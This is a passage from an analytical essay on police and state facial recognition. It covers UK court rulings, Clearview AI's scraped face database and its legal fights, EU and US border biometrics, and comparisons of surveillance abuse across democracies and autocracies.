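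Examples of the Russian case, *Glukhin*, being used against a democracy are harder to find. British judges have to take Strasbourg rulings into account, including those against Russia. But when the High Court ruled on London's cameras in April 2026, its press summary referred to Strasbourg case law in general without naming *Glukhin*. The Metropolitan Police could in any case have argued that their cameras differ from Moscow's, because they publish a policy, restrict who can go on a watchlist and have to consider the effect on protests.

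### What the London judges left undecided

In February 2024, face recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, with a picture of his brother. Officers near London Bridge held him for more than 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The police later paid him a settlement. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs Big Brother Watch, also challenged the force's policy.

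The claimants lost in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The High Court considered the issue on which Bridges had won, whether the rules left officers too much discretion. By then the Metropolitan Police had written the kind of rules that were missing in Cardiff. Officers could use live face recognition only in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggested that a particular person would be present. The judges decided that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

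The force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and picking those with crime rates in the top quarter for the local command area, and officers can also draw on "operational experience" (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The top-quarter standard is clear but relative. Even the safest part of London has a top quarter, so the police would still have hotspots if crime fell by half everywhere. Big Brother Watch argues that the definition lets them use the cameras across most of the city. The judges refused to admit the group's expert evidence on this because they did not think the policy's geographical reach settled whether it was lawful.

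Page warns against treating the ruling as a general approval of live face recognition. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they barely raised racial discrimination, so the judges did not decide whether London needs these cameras. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject speculative. Two months later, the Metropolitan Police were planning to install static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Thompson intends to appeal.

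The London police have also started using face recognition around demonstrations. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes a senior officer announcing its first use in a protest policing operation, in a part of Camden where people were likely to gather for a "Unite the Kingdom" event. The Moscow police had tracked down a man because he protested, whereas the London police were looking for people already on a watchlist. That difference is important, but a demonstrator walking past the cameras cannot check who is on the list. Carlo says she avoids protests where the police use the cameras. The judges gave little weight to much of her evidence because she was a campaigner offering opinions, though they accepted that live face recognition could affect the right to protest.

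### Do the cameras reduce crime?

A court weighing proportionality would consider how much good the cameras do. The British government's main evidence comes from Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them, and officers made 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office reports that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year before, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent.

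The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, even if officers would eventually have found some of them without the cameras. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence of the cameras' effect. Comparing the same months in two years accounts for the seasons, but it cannot show what would have happened in Croydon without the cameras. Crime might have been falling all over London. If the police chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely even without the cameras. Thieves may also have been avoiding the officers sent to stop people the software flagged, rather than the cameras. Some of the crime could have moved to the next neighbourhood.

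The cameras were also off most of the time. If the figure in the title of the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* counts only time in operation, officers used them for about 101 hours over 24 operations, or roughly 2 percent of the six months. They could still have reduced crime, because a single persistent offender can commit many offences and people may not know when the cameras are on. But a more convincing study would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras. If crime in those places had fallen by 8 percent, for example, the cameras could explain only 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall.

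Results were less impressive in Norwich, a smaller city in the east of England. In March 2026, Norfolk Police scanned more than 50,000 faces in three and a half hours and got two matches, according to *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich* (Rimmer, 2026). When they tried again on 21 November, they scanned more than 7,000 passers-by and got no matches, according to a Norwich Evening News report summarised in Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026).

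The lack of matches in November was unsurprising given the March rate of one match per 25,000 faces. At that rate, 7,000 scans would produce about 0.3 matches on average, and usually none. Even at Croydon's rate of one arrest per 2,700 people, the police would have found nobody about one time in 13. The difference between the two places matters more than one day without a match, because a deployment that is proportionate in Croydon could be hard to justify in Norwich, where the police scan far more people for each one they find.

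Inspector Toby Gosden, who oversaw the November operation, said the cameras had also led to "a great deal of positive engagement" with the public, according to Greatest Hits Radio's *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*. That may be true, but the police can talk to shoppers without scanning their faces.

The police have serious arguments for face recognition. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compares it to fingerprints and DNA. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that the police will fail if they cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Glukhin* that fighting crime depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Victims also have rights, and a woman benefits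 if a face scan helps police arrest her attacker, even if nobody can prove that the scan lowered the crime rate.

The Home Office says that its public consultation found strong support for face recognition and a wish for stronger safeguards on how widely the police use it. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so it is a poorer guide to public opinion than a survey of a random sample. But it suggests that many people want both face recognition and tighter rules.

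The Home Office also cites the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival in London, where officers used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Many parents would be glad that the police checked. Yet the police reported no breach by the other 79, which suggests that a watchlist can include people the police want to monitor as well as those they want to arrest. As the police add more such people, it becomes harder to defend scanning everyone else as a search for dangerous fugitives.

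### A law, a code and a watchdog

The Home Office admits that the existing rules are a patchwork. It plans a specific law requiring police face recognition to be proportionate and intelligence-led, so that officers could use it only when they believed that wanted people could be in the area. The government and a new watchdog would write a code of practice that every force had to follow. The watchdog would monitor the police and, in extreme cases, could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police software would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Shops and other businesses would get a separate code.

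These plans would meet some of the objections that succeeded in *Bridges*. Compulsory testing would make it much harder for a force to buy software without asking whether it was biased, and a national code could settle who may go on a watchlist. The rule about location looks weaker, and its effect will depend on how Parliament words it. In *Bridges*, the judges suggested that the police might need reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *would* be present. If the law requires only that they *could* be present, a force with several thousand people on its list could justify parking a van in almost any busy street.

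The government has already invested £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans available to police in England and Wales, without waiting for a law on the technology. Big Brother Watch welcomed the prospect of a law but was alarmed that the technology was expanding at the same time. The group says that the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million people's faces in 2025, more than the police of any other European capital or Western democracy.

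### Ban it or restrict it?

Campaigners disagree about what would satisfy them. Amnesty International, which runs Ban the Scan, wants an outright ban. Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition, campaigned for a ban on biometric mass surveillance while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. These groups think a better watchlist policy would not solve the problem, because the police would still scan everyone who passes the cameras.

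Big Brother Watch asks for less, at least in its legal campaign. It calls for strict limits on the police, and in its *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo says they should reserve live face recognition for the most serious cases. The group has also urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using it until Parliament legislates. Thompson and Carlo did not claim in court that the technology was unlawful in principle. This may be partly tactical, since a British court is more likely to strike down a vague policy than to outlaw a whole technology.

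The distinction will matter if the government's bill becomes law. People who object that the police are acting without clear rules might accept the cameras once Parliament had written good ones. Those who believe that scanning a crowd is always disproportionate would still object, perhaps more strongly, because the law would make the practice harder to challenge.

Big Brother Watch sometimes uses autocracy as a warning. When Norfolk Police announced their first deployment, the group's legal officer, Jasleen Chaggar, called the technology "more suited to authoritarian regimes than a democracy" (Big Brother Watch, *Facial recognition to be used in Norwich for the first time*, 2026). The comparison adds little to the legal argument, because the same six questions apply in Norwich and Moscow, but it makes sense politically. British voters who dislike what they have heard about surveillance in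 China or Russia may not want the same equipment outside their local shops.

The group concentrates on Britain because it is British, while international organisations have a wider reach. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, intervened in Glukhin's case to argue that face recognition threatened privacy and protest. Its statement welcoming the ruling, *European Court of Human Rights*, repeated its call for a moratorium on all biometric technologies, covering every state and private companies. A moratorium could be less permanent than the ban Amnesty wants, but this one would also stop companies from developing the technology. Privacy International added the case to its collection of examples as *ECtHR rules Russian use of facial recognition illegal*. The Strasbourg judges drew on research by OVD-Info, a Russian group that had studied how the police identified demonstrators from metro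 cameras, social media and passport photographs.

Campaigners in Britain have legal and political options that are no longer available in Russia. According to Big Brother Watch, the Metropolitan Police reviewed their policy after Thompson and Carlo began their case, and stopped putting victims and associates of listed people on watchlists under broad categories. The group has also met the policing minister to discuss the new law. A protester arrested on the Moscow metro today could not take a complaint like Glukhin's to the European Court of Human Rights, because the Court cannot hear cases about Russia's actions since it left the Convention.

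## What do face databases and border surveillance add to the rights case?

Edward Bridges could take the police who scanned him to court in his own country, but many people in scraped face databases and border systems can't do the same because a foreign government is searching for them. Police in Florida may be able to identify a woman in Leeds from a friend's holiday photographs, and an asylum seeker in Chicago has no vote on how American agents use his face.

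### How a scraped database works

Clearview AI, an American company, owns the best-known scraped face database. *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a ruling by Britain's Upper Tribunal, describes in detail how the database works, drawing on evidence from the company's general counsel.

Clearview uses programs called crawlers to copy photographs from public web pages, along with the page's address, any caption, and the name on a social media profile. It discards pictures without faces and converts each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as its template. It stores similar vectors near one another so it can search them quickly. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software converts the face in the same way and looks for the closest stored vectors. The officer sees up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, with a green circle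 for a very close likeness and an amber one for a weaker likeness. The officer can click through to the page each picture came from.

These links make the search much more revealing than a search of custody photographs. One picture might lead to a running club's results and another to a firm's staff page. The first tribunal to hear the case found that sample results revealed where people lived, what work they did, who they associated with and whether they had children. Clearview is also testing a tool that would take a match and search for possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, as Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

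It is difficult to stay out of Clearview's face database. The company's crawlers do not get past passwords, but they can copy any picture that a friend posts publicly. Its general crawler avoids websites marked off-limits to search engines, but some of its contractors' crawlers ignore those markings. Clearview no longer lets people in Britain ask it to stop using their pictures. It had more than 20 billion images in October 2022. By March 2026 it had more than 60 billion, or about seven for every person alive, according to the law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

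The judges in *Bridges* objected that South Wales Police had not said clearly enough who could go on a watchlist. With a scraped database, officers don't need to put anyone on a list, because almost everyone with a picture online is already in it. The remaining limits are on when officers may search and for whom. A police force could set strict limits, such as allowing searches only for serious crimes, but the person in the photograph would rarely find out whether officers had followed them.

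Some investigations do need a wider search. Police are unlikely to have a custody photograph of a missing teenager, but she may well be in her friends' pictures. In 2026, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a US federal agency, sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. According to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026), the agency's records show that it had already been using the software for months.

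A larger database also contains more lookalikes. At the Metropolitan Police's worst-case rate of 1 false match per 6,000 searches of 10,000 images each, a single search of 60 billion images would produce about 1,000 false matches. Clearview therefore needs a much stricter threshold, and its software returns nothing if no picture is similar enough. The software scored above 99 percent in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but officers still have to decide for themselves whether two pictures show the same person.

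Police can make serious mistakes with any face recognition software. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

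### Why British law struggles to reach an American supplier

British organisations ran 721 searches with Clearview's facial recognition software during a free trial in 2019 and 2020. By 2022 the company had no customers in Britain but had some in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. It says it sells only to organisations working in law enforcement or national security. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that the police at Nashville's airport have had the software since May 2020. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

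Campaigners filed complaints about Clearview in five countries in 2021, and every regulator involved found its conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Privacy International says the company has "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines. Clearview has little to lose in Europe because it has no customers there whom a regulator could order to stop paying. Campaigners have also filed a criminal complaint, which might worry executives more than a fine does if they want to visit Europe.

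The British case shows that a regulator may have to establish its jurisdiction before a tribunal considers whether Clearview's scraping was lawful. In May 2022, the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served it with an enforcement notice. The law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to its customers' monitoring, but ruled that the Commissioner had no power over it because those customers were foreign police and security agencies.

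The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. Clearview had relied on an exemption for activities outside the scope of EU law, which Britain had carried over into its own law. The judges decided that this exemption protected powers EU members had kept for themselves and did not cover foreign governments. International law gives foreign states immunity, which can extend to companies acting as their agents. But Clearview insisted that it was independent of its customers, and the judges found no authority for extending that immunity to an independent business selling a service. They also held that collecting and sorting faces for later use can count as monitoring even if no human looks at the results.

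Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company denies that it monitors anyone or that its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and it argues that the law does not cover services to foreign states (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It also says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

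That may be an exaggeration, but deleting only British faces would be hard. Clearview estimated in 2022 that just 2 percent of its images included location data. After a legal settlement in Illinois that year, it blocked photographs with Illinois location data and stopped making face templates from images on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. Those filters could easily miss a Chicagoan on holiday in Florida, and British versions would have the same weakness. To be sure of removing everyone in Britain, Clearview might have to delete pictures of many other people.

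Even if the Commissioner wins, the case will go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law. The Commissioner would then have to collect the fine from a company in America. Regulators have more power over police in their own countries. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). That helps protect Swedes from searches by Swedish police, but not by American agents.

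A government could also scrape the pictures itself. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, told the Upper Tribunal that international law already puts mass surveillance by foreign states beyond the reach of data protection regulators. The ruling against Clearview does not solve that problem, because it depended on the company being a private seller. If the Chinese police or the FBI built the same database with their own staff, the Information Commissioner would probably have no case. Only the government running the database could stop it, by choice or because it had signed an agreement with other states.

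### Identity checks at the border

Governments have a better case for checking faces at an airport than on a shopping street. A state may decide which foreigners can enter, so it needs to know who they are. Travellers sometimes use stolen or borrowed passports, and a tired officer can miss the difference between two similar faces. Software at a passport gate can do a simpler job than software behind a police camera, because it can compare the traveller with the photograph in their passport. The traveller knows that the check is happening, and an officer can step in if it fails. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, says that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs American border crossings, does not treat a face match as final proof of identity and looks at documents when there is a problem.

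Keeping the data afterwards is harder to justify. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025 and covers 29 European countries, replaces passport stamps with digital records. Adults from outside the EU who come for short stays have to give a face image and four fingerprints, which the system normally keeps for three years. Governments can use it to find out who has overstayed, and police can search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The system does not record EU citizens or foreigners who have residence permits.

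Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, can keep asylum seekers' fingerprints for ten years, though it deletes them if the person becomes an EU citizen. A law adopted in 2024 added face images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6, starting in June 2026. Governments use Eurodac to check whether someone has already claimed asylum in another member country, and they say that including young children will help trace those who go missing. These aims are legitimate, but *S. and Marper*, the ruling on unconvicted people's fingerprints, suggests that they may not justify keeping the data so long. Britain had kept those fingerprints indefinitely, which was worse than ten years, but it had at least suspected the people of a crime, whereas an asylum seeker's only connection with the authorities may be a request for protection.

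Campaigners argue that migrants get weaker protection because they are in a poor position to demand better. They usually cannot vote in the country that holds their data. People who fear deportation may not want to complain to that country's government, and people it has already deported will find it hard to attend a hearing. Some laws also make exceptions for immigration. The EU's AI Act bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, but Privacy International points out that the Act includes exemptions relating to national security and immigration.

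### Face recognition on American streets

In spring 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, introduced a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app searches government databases for a match. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that these databases contained more than 1.2 billion face images. They include records from the FBI, the State Department and state governments, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Agents can also run a "Super Query", which brings up information such as addresses and vehicles.

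By one estimate, from a Wired investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants. Wired found that the app's design does not allow it to identify people reliably on the street. The light there may be poor, and the person may have no passport to hand. Wired also found that the department approved the app only after abandoning its own privacy rules. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the campaign group Just Futures Law, links to a 404 Media report that the app misidentified the same woman twice.

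More accurate software would answer only part of the objection. EPIC and its allies wrote that ICE's use of the app would be "just as disturbing" if it were always right, because a face would give agents access to so much other information. ICE could reply that agents who have lawfully stopped someone need to know who it is, and that an accurate scan might let a citizen go sooner. But the scan also takes away the choice to withhold one's identity. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a person asked for papers can refuse to speak and accept the consequences, but an agent can still scan their face.

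Illinois has sued the Department of Homeland Security. The state alleges that the government keeps everything it collects with Mobile Fortify for 15 years, including data about US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. In February 2026, the government's lawyers said they would ask the court to dismiss the case, partly for lack of jurisdiction, as Mustafa (2026) records in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. The judge might therefore dismiss the case without ruling on whether the scanning is lawful.

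### Do these tools spread to citizens?

Rights groups often say that governments test surveillance on migrants and then use it on everyone else. Mobile Fortify is good evidence for at least part of this. The border agency CBP developed it, and agents then used it in cities far from any border. Bloomberg reported that agents had used the department's images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group, says that agents in Minneapolis and Chicago also scanned legal observers. In an Ars Technica report listed by Just Futures Law, one protester said that she lost her place in Global Entry, a scheme that speeds trusted travellers through American airports, after an agent scanned her face. If the scan was the reason, using a border tool at a protest affected how she was treated at the border.

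Agents use the app to find out who is a citizen, so they were always likely to scan some citizens, even without a change in the government's policy on citizens.

The spread to local police is less certain. CBP released a separate app for them in November 2025, but three months later Just Futures Law could not tell whether any department was using it, and it was no longer in Google's app store. ICE then made a larger plan, which Cox (2026) revealed in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify*. The plan would give a similar app to more than 1,200 police departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some already had access by June 2026, but 1,200 is the number of departments in the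 plan, not the number using the app.

ICE is connecting the records of its deportation officers with those of its criminal investigators, according to Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026). A photograph that an agent took to check someone's immigration status could then be used in an unrelated investigation years later.

Face recognition doesn't always reach citizens this way. South Wales Police first used it on shoppers and concert crowds, and ordinary police were among Clearview's early users. Protecting migrants would close one route by which surveillance reaches citizens, but police could still buy the same software directly.

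### Whom would a ban protect?

Amodei wants democracies to ban "domestic" mass surveillance, and Anthropic has set its own limit on surveillance of Americans. An international agreement would have to define "domestic" more carefully.

Agents on the street could not follow a ban on face scanning that protected only citizens, because they would have to scan people to find out who was a citizen. Software could exempt citizens automatically only if the government gave it a database of all their faces. A government could also strip its opponents of citizenship and then watch them legally.

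An agreement could instead protect everyone on a state's territory, which would be closer to existing European law. The European Convention on Human Rights covers foreigners within a state's jurisdiction, and Britain's data protection law covers people in Britain whatever their nationality. This version would protect the asylum seeker in Chicago and most people living under an autocracy, so it is attractive to anyone worried about lock-in. But it would not protect the woman in Leeds from a search by American police, or a Chinese exile in London whom Beijing identified from pictures of a protest. Exiles are often among the people best placed to organise opposition to a dictatorship.

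The broadest version would protect anyone a state can reach, including people abroad. Rights campaigners would have good reason to prefer it, but it would restrict foreign intelligence work, which few governments would give up. A ban on building databases of scraped face images might provide some of the same protection more easily. Crawlers can't distinguish citizens from foreigners, so the ban would have to protect both. But it would not cover the face images that governments collect themselves, so drafters would still need a rule for travellers waiting at passport control, who have reached a country but not yet entered it.

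## Does the type of regime decide whether surveillance is abused and whether it can be undone?

Those who focus on autocracies assume that surveillance is more dangerous when a government does not have to win elections. Rights campaigners reply that a face scan is just as intrusive in a democracy. The evidence partly supports both sides. Democracies buy AI surveillance at least as readily as autocracies do, and their officials misuse it too, though the clearest cases of using it to prevent political opposition come from China and Russia. Democracies have a bigger advantage in undoing surveillance than in preventing its abuse, because residents can press elected councils to end it.

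### Buying surveillance and abusing it

Three years before he counted 97 countries with AI surveillance, Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, searched news reports, company documents and other public sources for signs of it in 176 countries. He looked for face recognition, "smart policing" software that analyses data for the police, and city-wide sensor networks with a public security function. At least 75 countries had one or more of these, and advanced democracies were the most likely to:

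| Type of government | Share with AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral and illiberal democracies | 41% |
| Electoral and competitive autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which governments will adopt AI surveillance. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology.

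The table probably makes autocracies look better than they are. Advanced democracies tend to be richer, and their governments publish more about what they buy. Feldstein also left out eight countries for which he had only circumstantial evidence, including the non-democracies Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan.

The index also records only whether a country has the equipment, so a government with a single face recognition project counts the same as China's. Because the index does not measure abuse, Feldstein relies on what he knows about countries such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia when he writes that autocracies are "more prone to abuse" AI surveillance. He thinks the best guide to whether a government will abuse it is the quality of the country's governance, including its past human-rights violations and the independence of its institutions.

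In his 2022 update, Feldstein added that governments which curtail political liberties tend to go on to abuse surveillance technology. This pattern helps identify where abuse is likely, but it is partly circular, since a government that already jails its critics is likely to use any new tool to find more of them. It also suggests that whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy may matter less than how well its courts and press work. India, for example, holds competitive elections, yet its police have used face recognition in sweeping searches of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims and migrants live.

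Some governments get little from the surveillance systems they buy. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Counting cameras is therefore a poor way to estimate how close a government is to controlling its population.

### Six systems, four of them in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares individual systems instead of whole countries. Its three researchers, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, chose six systems and followed each through ten stages, from the original idea to testing, oversight and its present state. They looked for features that would help a government do any of six things they consider characteristic of authoritarianism:

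- **Coercive capacity:** concentrating the power to use or threaten force
- **Accountability erosion:** weakening or removing oversight
- **Symbolic safeguards:** keeping rules that nobody really enforces
- **Information control:** monopolising or manipulating information, including through invasive monitoring
- **Anticipatory repression:** intimidating or arresting people before they have acted
- **Boundary control:** excluding particular groups, especially minorities, from political life and human rights

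The researchers expected the enabling features to vary significantly with the type of regime but found no clear pattern. The table below lists the characteristics they linked to each system, with the regime classifications from V-Dem's 2025 report.

| System | Purpose | Regime | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras, United States | Reading car licence plates | Liberal democracy | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
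| Face recognition vans, Britain | Finding people on watchlists | Electoral democracy | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | Boundary control |
| Lavender, used by Israel in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Electoral democracy | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combining data on residents for the police | Closed autocracy | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
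| Sfera, Moscow | Recognising faces on the metro | Electoral autocracy | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

The worst system in a democracy was Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza. It misidentified people about 10 percent of the time. The army said that analysts checked each target against international law, but investigative reporters found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. People in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, so Israel's democracy gave them little protection. American immigration agents' face scans raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

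However, the researchers linked only the Chinese and Russian systems to information control and anticipatory repression, the characteristics that matter most for lock-in. In Xinjiang, police combine residents' biometric, medical, location and communications data with other records, including databases of second-hand cars. Officials can also report that somebody has donated to a mosque. The cameras use advanced software, but police follow fairly simple rules about whom to detain. In Moscow, police used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports from 2022. Other past protesters said officers arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they had no protest planned.

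This supports the autocracy-focused view more strongly than the researchers' own conclusion does, but the blanks in the table are unreliable. The researchers did not link a network that records cars in more than 6,000 American cities to information control, although their definition includes invasive monitoring, which could easily describe it. They did not link the Xinjiang platform to accountability erosion either, but that doesn't suggest its oversight works. They had less information about oversight in China and Russia, and of the Israeli system, than elsewhere.

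Six systems with such different purposes also cannot show how common a problem is. The researchers relied on public sources and looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that might restrain those practices for later work. The study therefore does not test the effect of independent courts, elections and a free press, the protections that most distinguish democracies from autocracies.

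### Breaking the rules and following them

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells the plate readers in the table. A camera photographs each passing car and software reads its plate, so officers can later look up where the car has been. Police forces can also share their records, which lets an officer follow a car far beyond their own town.

More than 50 American officers have faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners, according to a Washington Post investigation described by Fortune (2026). These officers were breaking the rules, whereas the Moscow police who detained protesters were doing what the state wanted. A woman whose ex-husband tracks her car is in danger under either regime, but the American government has no reason to protect the officer, while the Russian government would have to act against its own policy to stop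 the detentions.

Much of what American police do with Flock falls between those extremes. Officers have to record why they are searching, but their reasons are often too vague to check. In Cleveland, officials had told residents that protections would stop immigration agents from exploiting the city's data. Truthout reported that journalists then found 160 immigration-related searches in about a month of records. According to a City of Berkeley document (2026), police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on a setting that gave federal agencies access to the city's data, in breach of state law.

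The number of known abuses is a bad basis for comparing countries, since a democracy could appear worse just because its journalists found more. Americans know about the Cleveland searches because the software kept records and journalists obtained them. Glukhin's case showed that Moscow's police did not have to keep such records.

Regime type seems to affect who abuses surveillance and why more than whether it is abused. Democracies have plenty of dishonest officers and weak rules, and they can treat people outside the electorate brutally. But none of these sources documents a democracy doing to its own citizens what China has done in Xinjiang.

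### Similar rules in London and Hong Kong

In November 2026, Hong Kong's police said they would add face recognition to the city's CCTV network that month. Officers will need an inspector's approval to search it, and the police will keep data for up to 180 days, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026). The police plan to cover 60,000 cameras by 2028 and to connect cameras in shopping malls, which they say is legal under the city's privacy laws.

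London's rules are partly similar to Hong Kong's. A senior officer has to approve each live face recognition operation, and in both cities the person who gives permission works for the police. Hong Kong's rule is stricter in one respect than the usual American practice with Flock, which lets officers search for a car after typing in a reason.

The biggest difference in the rules is how long police keep data. London's live system almost immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match the watchlist. If Hong Kong's 180-day retention period applies to ordinary footage, police there could look for everyone who attended a meeting five months earlier. London's police could do something similar with stored CCTV, but their live system does not build an archive for such searches.

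The cities differ much more in their institutions outside the police. Londoners elect their mayor and members of Parliament, who can change the rules, and Shaun Thompson could challenge the police in court. Hong Kong's courts also review official decisions, but the city's leader chooses which judges may hear national security cases. Since 2021, Hong Kong's voters have directly elected only 20 of its 90 legislators, and a government-appointed committee vets every candidate.

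These differences may not matter much to a shopper whom police mistake for a thief, because authorities in either city might correct the error and release the shopper. The differences matter far more to an opposition politician. A London candidate can win votes by promising to remove the cameras, while a Hong Kong candidate would first need the committee's permission to stand.

Londoners have not used their votes to remove face recognition, and Thompson lost in the High Court. Elections and courts give people ways to stop surveillance, but people may decide not to use them, or may lose. Hong Kong's police have only just begun to connect the cameras, so it is too early to say how they will behave.

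### Cameras and protest in China

In mainland China, protests can lead local governments to buy more surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of unrest with government purchasing records. According to ScienceBlog, they used 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, local officials bought more face recognition, and this reduced later unrest.

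The second effect was hard to show because nobody can count protests that did not happen. MIT News explains that the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest in some conditions than in others. Weather that normally encouraged protest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than it did elsewhere.

This is some of the best evidence that surveillance can weaken resistance, one of the three threats that Clare thinks a permanent regime would have to overcome. It is not evidence that surveillance makes a regime last longer, because the Chinese Communist Party was already secure before it bought these cameras, and fewer local protests might not have changed its prospects. Places that buy more face recognition may also hire more police or censor more news, so the weather comparison could include some of the effects of policing and censorship.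 Protest counts based on news reports would also miss protests that censors had hidden.

*AI-tocracy* also describes how the arrangement could sustain itself. Companies that won government contracts developed more new software for both the state and commercial customers, and became more likely to export their products. The economists suggest that the government's spending on control could support innovation, which would strengthen the government. It is unclear whether the exports strengthen governments elsewhere. In his 2022 update, Feldstein quoted the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who described rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad as "thin to nonexistent".

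The study covers only China, so it cannot show that democracies respond to protest differently. Feldstein noted in his first index that police in Baltimore have also used face recognition to monitor and arrest protesters. A democratic city might well buy more cameras after a riot, but hundreds of local governments in the United States took cameras down when Americans objected to the cameras themselves.

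### Getting rid of plate readers

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two American cities over plate readers, has listed 284 local governments that ended plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. Most of the recent entries involve Flock.

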